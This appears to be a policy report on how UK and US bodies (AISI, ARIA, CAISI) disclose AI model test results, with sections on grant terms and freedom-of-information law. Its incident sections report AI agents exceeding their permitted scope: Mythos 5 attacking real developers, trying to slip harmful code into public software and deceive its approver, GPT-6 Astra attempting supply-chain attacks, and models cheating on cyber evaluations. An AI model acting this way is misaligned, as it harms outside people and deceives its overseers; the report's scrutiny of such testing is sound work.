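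The results on safeguards have a more serious gap. AISI found that, of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of harmful request. Readers can't tell whether the same company made both models. If it did, it had greatly improved its safeguards, but if different companies made them, one may simply have been careless. Ministers would need to respond differently in each case.

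AISI also withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is easier to justify. The models' anonymity is imperfect because several charts arrange results by release date, so a reader with a list of launches could guess which model set some of the records. Leaving out the names may therefore do more to hide developers' results from casual readers than from rivals.

### The named evaluations of 2026

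In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Such simulated networks are called cyber ranges. AISI also named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

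AISI gave the number of attempts as well as the successes, so readers can see how uncertain the results are. The model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which shows that it could do so but is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

In July AISI named three Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3, which it could test without the developers' cooperation. It assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations, a finding that reflected badly on OpenAI.

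AISI also published research that should make readers careful with its scores. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another post that summer it showed that giving agents more computing power changed their measured ability. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know how much computing power the model had and whether AISI checked how the model reached its answer.

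### The December report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI published its most detailed named result on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range so far. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for a model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

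| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is evidence that the range was difficult. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is harder to interpret because it excludes runs that did not finish.

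*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the page for the technical paper, gives AISI's main warning, which is that the results do not reflect performance in public use because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Alert staff at a real company might have caught the intrusion. But the models also found ways in that AISI had not anticipated, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of the test's design.

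AISI added little risk by naming GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that can break into a well-defended network for $168. OpenAI had already given the model its "Critical" rating for cyber capability at launch, and customers can't switch off the safeguards as AISI did. AISI said its results supported the rating, which gave the public a second opinion on a claim that would otherwise have rested on OpenAI's word.

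### Has naming become normal?

AISI has nearly done this for hacking tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But no title or summary on its blog up to late October 2026 names a model from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. AISI had early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, yet no post is devoted to a Gemini model. AISI's research papers sometimes name the models they use, so readers could find more by searching them. AISI wrote in the December report that it expected to test models from other companies.

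Whether AISI names a model also depends on the subject. Since the joint reports of 2024, it has not put a model's name in the title or summary of a post about chemical or biological risks, which is consistent with the argument about hazardous detail. It also has not published a ranking of safeguards by named model, the comparison most likely to embarrass a company. Because ministers have refused to list the models tested, outsiders cannot calculate what share of its tests AISI has published.

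AISI has usually published the results of its pre-deployment tests shortly after a model's release. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and AISI published its report about two weeks after the launch and eighteen days after the last test, which is quick for government research. Whether results appear before or after release matters less for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations and most readers could not test it themselves.

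AISI publishes least about what developers changed in response to its findings, so readers must usually rely on the company's own documents for that. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI writes that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this partly on "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation", and it retests the model against jailbreaks found earlier. That wording doesn't identify which flaws AISI found. Companies also choose which repairs to describe, even if they describe them accurately.

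The public can also first learn of a test from a source other than AISI. In early September, the security company Socket published Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which reported that independent tests had found the model exceeding its permitted scope. AISI published a post on similar behaviour about three weeks later.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

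AISI's most candid publication describes its own mistakes in the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. In the worst incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into publicly used software and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

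AISI published an account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these figures for the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The shares are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in general. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online.

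AISI explained in some detail how it had contributed to the incident. Besides leaving internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. An error in some of the instructions also led agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It had also relied on general security monitoring, and nobody watched the exercise as it ran.

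According to the account, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. That delay raised the possibility that staff had missed earlier cases. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

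AISI's post does not name the software project that the agent attacked. The privacy of the people involved is a good reason to leave the name out, though none of the usual reasons for secrecy applies. AISI had contacted those affected, and readers could understand what had gone wrong without the name. It is harder to justify leaving out the names of the five models that stayed within bounds, because readers could have used them to consider whether those models were safer or merely less capable.

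Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI also released a 35-page technical report, and that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools. A stunt by AISI seems unlikely, since much of its account concerns its own errors. But a public body has an interest in showing that its subject is important, so an outside check would help. AISI said it intended to arrange an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As of 26 October, AISI's blog had no post announcing the outcome.

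AISI followed up twice in October. On 1 October, it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and was resuming most of its testing. It had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them. The pause overlapped with the weeks when Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, so for part of September AISI would probably not have run its riskiest cyber tests on that model even if it had received it. The loss of access still mattered for other kinds of test.

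The second follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), was published on 23 October. To investigate why the model had behaved as it did, the researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran models in it. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

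Other companies' models also behaved this way, so their customers have reason to want AISI to name the models in the results it discloses next. If Mythos 5 were the only one, Anthropic could fix the problem and AISI's report would mainly be a record of it. The investigation concentrated on Mythos 5 because its behaviour was the most severe, so the public knows much less about why GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions.

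### What each publication disclosed

The table compares the main publications with the six parts of a finding. "Not tested" means AISI measured what a model could do but did not look for ways past its safeguards.

| Publication | That a test took place | Which model | Headline result | Method | Exact weaknesses | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First results, May 2024 | Yes | Colour names only | Yes, for each colour | In outline | No | No |
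| Joint UK–US reports, November and December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without the private tasks | No | No |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | As a total of over 30 systems | No | Pooled | In outline, without high-risk tasks | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview results, April and May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In outline | Not tested | Not tested |
| Incident report and follow-ups, August to October 2026 | Yes, with dates | The two that misbehaved | Yes | Yes, including AISI's errors | In general terms | AISI described its own changes |
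| Zero Energy report, December 2026 | Yes, with dates | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the main limits | Not tested | Not tested |

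## Do the same rules cover research grants and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency?

AISI decides what to publish about its own tests, but it has much less control over research it pays others to do. Some public money for AI safety does not pass through AISI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious projects with a high risk of failure, spent £14.6 million on mathematics for safe AI in 2025–26, and it is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act.

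### What grant holders must publish

The usual standard for publicly funded research in Britain is the open-access policy of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. Researchers with UKRI money must make their peer-reviewed articles free to read as soon as they are published, normally under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them. The policy does not require researchers to publish, so someone whose experiment fails can leave the results unpublished.

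AISI's first grant scheme required more disclosure. It funded research on "systemic" safety, which means protecting services such as banks and hospitals from the effects of AI, rather than making the models themselves safer. The guidance for applicants, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), lets grant holders keep the intellectual property in their work. But they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public, and must release any software as open source, unless UKRI agrees otherwise in writing. The duty to share would therefore cover the results of failed experiments too.

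The Alignment Project is AISI's larger and more recent scheme, for research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as people intend. AISI chose the first 60 grant holders from more than 800 applications. For the projects AISI funds itself, DSIT published a standard grant agreement that applicants cannot negotiate. Under this agreement too, researchers own what they produce, and DSIT gets a free licence to use and publish the material in support of other projects. Researchers can charge publishing costs to the grant, but no clause obliges them to publish.

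| Term | UKRI open-access policy | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project, where AISI pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | None, but published articles must be free to read | Every reasonable effort to share results | None |
| Ownership of results | Not covered | Grant holder | Grant holder, with a free licence for the department |
| Open-source software | Not required | Required | Not required |
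| Official approval before publication | Not required | Not in AISI's guidance | Not required |
| Security | Not covered | "Trusted research" practices | No review of results |

Even without a duty to publish, academics funded by the Alignment Project have reason to do so, because they build careers on publications. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also tells applicants to explain how they will share their findings. The application becomes part of the signed agreement, so officials could hold a team to a promise to publish a paper. But teams have little incentive to write up failures, and a company may prefer to keep a useful result to itself. AISI will usually know about such results, since grant holders must send it regular progress reports and a final report on their findings, but the terms don't commit AISI to publishing those reports. A member of the public could request them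 from the Cabinet Office, subject to the usual exemptions.

### Sensitive results

Suppose a university team with an Alignment Project grant discovers a sequence of prompts that defeats the safeguards of Larkfield's fictional model Tern 2. If AISI's own staff had found it, they would have told Larkfield and kept the prompts secret. The grant agreement doesn't require the team to do either. The team would have to report its progress to AISI within about a month, but it could post the prompts online before then. Most researchers would warn the company first because that is the custom in computer security.

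The security condition in the systemic grants covers "trusted research", UKRI's name for precautions in international collaboration, such as checking who a foreign partner is and protecting valuable data. AISI can suspend a grant if a team neglects these precautions, but they don't give officials a chance to read a paper before it is published.

The Alignment Project agreement has a broad confidentiality clause. Grant holders may not disclose the department's confidential information, which is defined to include anything the two sides develop during the project. Since the researchers own their results, they may probably publish them. It is less clear whether they may publish results that an AISI scientist helped to produce. Such results are likely, because AISI offers grant holders the support of its own experts. A careful university lawyer would want this settled in writing before the work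 began.

Another clause lets the department stop or reclaim a grant if one of the recipient's employees brings the department into disrepute. This might make researchers hesitate to report that AISI's tests were unreliable, though punishing them would probably harm the department's reputation more than the finding itself. Grant holders are freer than AISI's staff when giving evidence to a select committee. They can charge the cost to the grant and, unlike civil servants, they don't speak on a minister's behalf.

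All this applies only to research that AISI funds. The Alignment Project had £27 million when AISI announced the first grants, including £5.6 million, about a fifth, from OpenAI. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI and ARIA among the other backers. Each funder may set its own terms, and companies that apply face extra conditions. Two teams in the same government programme could therefore have different rights to publish, and a private funder has no duty to disclose its contract.

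### Why ARIA is outside the Freedom of Information Act

Most new public bodies must answer freedom of information (FOI) requests, but ministers chose to exempt ARIA, which was set up under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. Boris Johnson's government had modelled it on DARPA, the US defence research agency. Ministers argued that FOI requests would burden a small staff who needed to move quickly and take risks, and that Parliament could rely on ARIA's annual report and audited accounts instead.

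Labour opposed the exclusion. Its science spokesperson at the time was Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Critics pointed out that DARPA itself must answer requests under the American freedom of information law. They also argued that an agency with unusual freedom to spend public money on projects likely to fail needed more scrutiny than most. ARIA's current chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously ran research programmes at DARPA under that law.

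Answering information requests would probably be a small burden for ARIA. If it received 100 requests a year and each took 24 hours of searching, the most that a government department has to do, the searches would take 2,400 hours, or the work of about one and a half people. Doubling that to allow for reading and redacting documents gives about three people, in an agency that had 86 staff in March 2026 and spent £152 million that year. AISI is a similar size, and its department manages to answer requests about it.

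A better argument for the exclusion is that researchers might hesitate to propose strange ideas if a rival or a newspaper could ask to see them. But the Act already has exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and unfinished research, which could protect most proposals without excluding the whole agency.

The exclusion also has gaps. British universities and the government department that sponsors ARIA must answer FOI requests about work that ARIA funds. In 2025–26 universities received 38% of the money that ARIA awarded, and other public bodies received 12%. Some of these recipients are abroad, but requesters could still ask about a large share of ARIA's projects if they knew which university to ask. They could not send FOI requests to the companies, which received 21%.

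### What ARIA's annual report discloses

ARIA's Act requires it to produce an annual report and accounts, which go before Parliament. *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), published in July 2026, is a good test of how much information a statutory reporting duty makes public, because AI safety was one of ARIA's largest areas of spending.

ARIA's main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, tries to produce mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave, so that people don't have to rely only on testing. The programme belongs to a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI, where spending rose from £2.3 million to £14.6 million in a year and accounted for 11% of ARIA's research spending. The Comptroller and Auditor General certified ARIA's accounts.

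The total may leave out some work that readers would call AI safety. ARIA spent another £322,000 on an area that includes a programme to help AI agents deal with one another securely, and the accounts don't break down either figure by project.

ARIA disclosed very little about the research itself. It wrote that it had pivoted parts of Safeguarded AI "to strengthen the technical foundations and tooling needed for future approaches". Its chair wrote that ARIA had made bold revisions to its AI work because the technology was advancing so fast. Readers can't tell from this which projects ARIA stopped, what they had cost or what they had found. The report records £20,492 of fruitless payments and 30 networking events held by one of ARIA's partners, but it doesn't name any team working on Safeguarded AI or give any of the programme's results.

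This is partly because ARIA used the report to describe new and expanded research areas and referred readers to its website for the rest. The website has more, including ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page of answers to applicants from the programme's 2024 funding rounds, but ARIA publishes such pages by choice. It gave Parliament one sentence about the largest change to its AI safety work. Fisher wrote in the annual report that "a well-understood failure is often the most direct path to progress", but other researchers can learn from a failure only if ARIA tells them what failed.

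ARIA reported that its board members declare their interests, which its website lists, and that none had had material transactions with the agency apart from their pay. Checking for transactions can miss influence that involves no payment. For example, board member Max Jaderberg works for Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind, another Alphabet company, is an unpaid partner of ARIA, and DeepMind's chief executive advises the agency. ARIA disclosed all these links, and none is improper, but readers have to connect them for themselves. The online register may also be incomplete. ARIA explained in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) that people had declared their personal shareholdings but that it had not published them.

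### The chair's job at Anthropic

The most serious conflict arose after the report came out. At the start of September 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to keep his post at ARIA, where his term ran until 2030.

The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, citing the news site Sifted, reported that ARIA had defended the arrangement. ARIA said that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had formally reviewed it and that Clifford would step back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. Anthropic also said that his new job would not conflict with his ARIA work.

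Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was not satisfied. In her letter of 4 September, she asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing, and how it would stop Clifford from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident. She also asked whether some conflicts of interest were too serious to manage by having the person step back.

Stepping back works best when a conflict concerns a few identifiable decisions. Much of ARIA's work now involves AI, from Safeguarded AI to its efforts to automate laboratory research, so a chair who left the room whenever the subject could matter to Anthropic would miss a good deal of the agency's business. ARIA and Anthropic both backed the Alignment Project, so Clifford would have chaired one of its funders while working for another.

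Clifford resigned on 7 September, three days after the letter, saying that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Figueiredo reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (2026) that he had agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

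There is no evidence that Clifford misused his position. The public learned of the conflict because he announced the job himself, and he resigned after an MP and the press objected. ARIA's two formal arrangements for openness had little to do with either the disclosure or the resignation. The annual report covered the year to March, so a report mentioning his job would not have been due until 2027. Anyone can request the government's review of the arrangement from the department that carried it out, but not from ARIA.

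### AISI and ARIA compared

| | AISI | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Part of the Cabinet Office | Separate public body with its own Act |
| FOI requests | Yes, through its department | No |
| Annual report of its own required by law | No | Yes |
| Audited accounts of its own | No | Yes |
| Published account of AI safety findings | Nearly 100 blog posts by October 2026, by choice | Almost nothing in the 2025–26 annual report |

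AISI has told the public far more about its findings than ARIA has told Parliament, although only ARIA has a statutory duty to report. The law ensures that ARIA produces a report every year with reliable spending figures, and ARIA can't quietly stop reporting the way AISI could stop updating its blog. But ARIA decides how much to write about each programme.

After an FOI request, DSIT published the interests that Clifford had declared for his role at AISI. Nobody could have used the Freedom of Information Act to get the same information from ARIA. Ministers could change that without a new ARIA Act, because the Freedom of Information Act lets them add public bodies by order to the list of those it covers.

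## How does the United States report on its government testing?

The American testing centre is in much the same legal position as AISI. It is part of a government department, has no Act of its own and depends on companies for access to unreleased models. But since 2025 most of its published evaluations have been of Chinese models, with American models included mainly for comparison.

### A testing centre with three names

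The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It was part of NIST, an agency in the Department of Commerce. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute stayed open. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

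CAISI has since changed its name again, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Most of the centre's evaluations carry the older name, CAISI.

A Commerce Secretary can easily reorganise or rename the centre because its legal basis is NIST's general powers. Those powers come partly from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the yearly defence bill (House Science Committee, 2026). The Act directs NIST to develop measurements and standards for AI, but Congress passed it nearly three years before the centre existed.

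NIST lists six tasks for CAISI, and publishing test results is not among them. The tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and comparing American systems with those of adversaries.

CAISI's predecessor made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since renegotiated both, and on 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that, under these, developers may supply models with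 reduced or no safeguards. The administration did not disclose the detailed terms, so the public, as in Britain, has little information about whether a company can review or block a report.

### What Congress can expect to learn

No Act of Congress appears to require CAISI to report its test results. The 2020 Act requires a committee of agencies to send Congress a yearly summary of their AI budgets, but that summary does not include test results.

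Congress also controls the centre's money. In 2024 it allowed up to $10 million for the institute in the explanatory statement to that year's spending law. Appropriations committees often use these statements to ask an agency for a report or a briefing. No such request for CAISI's test results appears to have been published, and a committee could receive a briefing in private anyway.

A congressional committee has stronger powers to obtain the test results than its British equivalent. It can subpoena a government department, whereas a select committee needs a vote of the whole House of Commons to compel one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, can also examine whether a programme is achieving its aims. But the majority party normally controls a committee's subpoenas, and its members may not want to embarrass a President of their own party.

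### The order of June 2026

Trump gave the most sensitive tests to other agencies in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, has the decisive role.

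The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency must develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model meets that threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, under terms that include nondisclosure. Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult.

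The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not require them to report the assessments to Congress or the public. If the NSA tested Tern 2, the hypothetical model from Larkfield, the company might learn that its model was covered without its customers learning this or how the NSA had decided.

The intelligence committees in Congress may have a stronger claim to this information than the science committees. A separate law requires the President to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, although testing a commercial product may not count as one. Their members could not repeat classified results in public.

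Classification is a reasonable way to protect test tasks that describe how to attack real systems, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch an error. An error could have serious consequences because the government sometimes acts against individual models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

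The administration also kept the rules of the voluntary scheme secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had announced the finished framework on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A general description of the scheme would not show anyone how to carry out an attack, so the need to protect hazardous details can't justify withholding the whole framework.

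### The reported pause in publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI was to continue testing and share its results within government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked companies to hold new models back from AISI.

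Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings helped other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd supported the administration's security aims, but he had no official notice of the pause to cite and relied on the newspaper's report.

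CAISI soon published again. It finished an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Six days later it published a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Either the pause was short or it did not cover Chinese models.

Over the same months the White House took more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI, and that three of its senior officials would now move to the White House and report to them. In November *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

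Another version of that story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre has no permanent leader and has "stopped publishing its research". The second claim is too broad if taken literally, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The claim better describes CAISI's work on American models.

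### What a CAISI report contains

For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested that it was about as capable as American models released two months earlier.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it knew the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Two of the benchmarks used questions that were not public.

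| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software in another language (private test) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Overall score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

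CAISI calculates the overall score with a method that examiners use to compare students. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

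A single score for all abilities hides the fact that DeepSeek's model was close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking and on the private software test. The model may have learned some public questions during training, or the public tests may have been too easy to separate good models. CAISI also reported a result that was awkward for American companies. On five of the seven tests where it compared costs, DeepSeek's model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability.

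Of the six parts of a finding, CAISI disclosed the test, the model, the results and much of the method. It did not look for weaknesses in the safeguards this time, but it had done so in its first DeepSeek report. That report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* from September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

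### Why are the reports about Chinese models?

A practical explanation is that CAISI owes Chinese developers no confidentiality. For its GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers. It didn't need permission from the developer, Z.ai, and didn't risk losing access by publishing. When an American company lends CAISI a model before release, CAISI has to respect its contract with the company and has a working relationship to protect.

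That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because CAISI can also download American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, yet it appears to have published no report devoted to gpt-oss. CAISI included the model only as a comparison, in the first DeepSeek report and in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025.

Agreements don't prevent publication altogether, either. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it published its joint reports with AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave scores for named American models with some safeguards turned off that the public can't switch off. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. The American companies may have been happy to have those results published,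 because their models scored higher than GLM-5.2.

National competition better explains which models CAISI reports on. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, as NIST acknowledged in its first DeepSeek report. Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has no known instruction to publish equivalent reports on American models.

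Competition doesn't seem to have determined the results, though, because CAISI published findings that favor Chinese models. Besides DeepSeek's lower costs, it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was much less censored in English than in Chinese, and that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

Confidentiality may still affect how much CAISI discloses about American models in its reports. The text of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) names the Chinese model but mostly gives averages for American models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. This comparison does not show which American company's model performed best.

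Americans sometimes learn about flaws in American AI products from the companies that make them. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

### Three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone can request CAISI's records under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). An agency normally has 20 working days to respond and must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from exempt material. Three of the Act's nine exemptions matter most to AI testing, and unlike many British exemptions, none of the three has a public interest test. Since 2016, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

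Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that officials have properly classified. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials must be able to identify the damage that disclosure could do to national security. They may not classify something to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Judges can check the decision but usually defer to the agency. The exemption would protect the NSA's tests, but not CAISI's unclassified ones unless someone classified the results.

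Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such statute, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. After hackers attacked Google in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with the company. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny that it had any. The NSA could give the same response about its dealings with Larkfield.

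A second statute could let CAISI withhold its own results. When a federal laboratory signs a cooperative research and development agreement with a company, the law allows the laboratory to withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint research for up to five years. CAISI has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Axios quotes a spokesperson who called the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding. Those would not carry this protection unless they also met the statute's conditions.

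Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food stamp programme. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the shops had not shown that disclosure would cause them "substantial competitive harm", a test from 1974.

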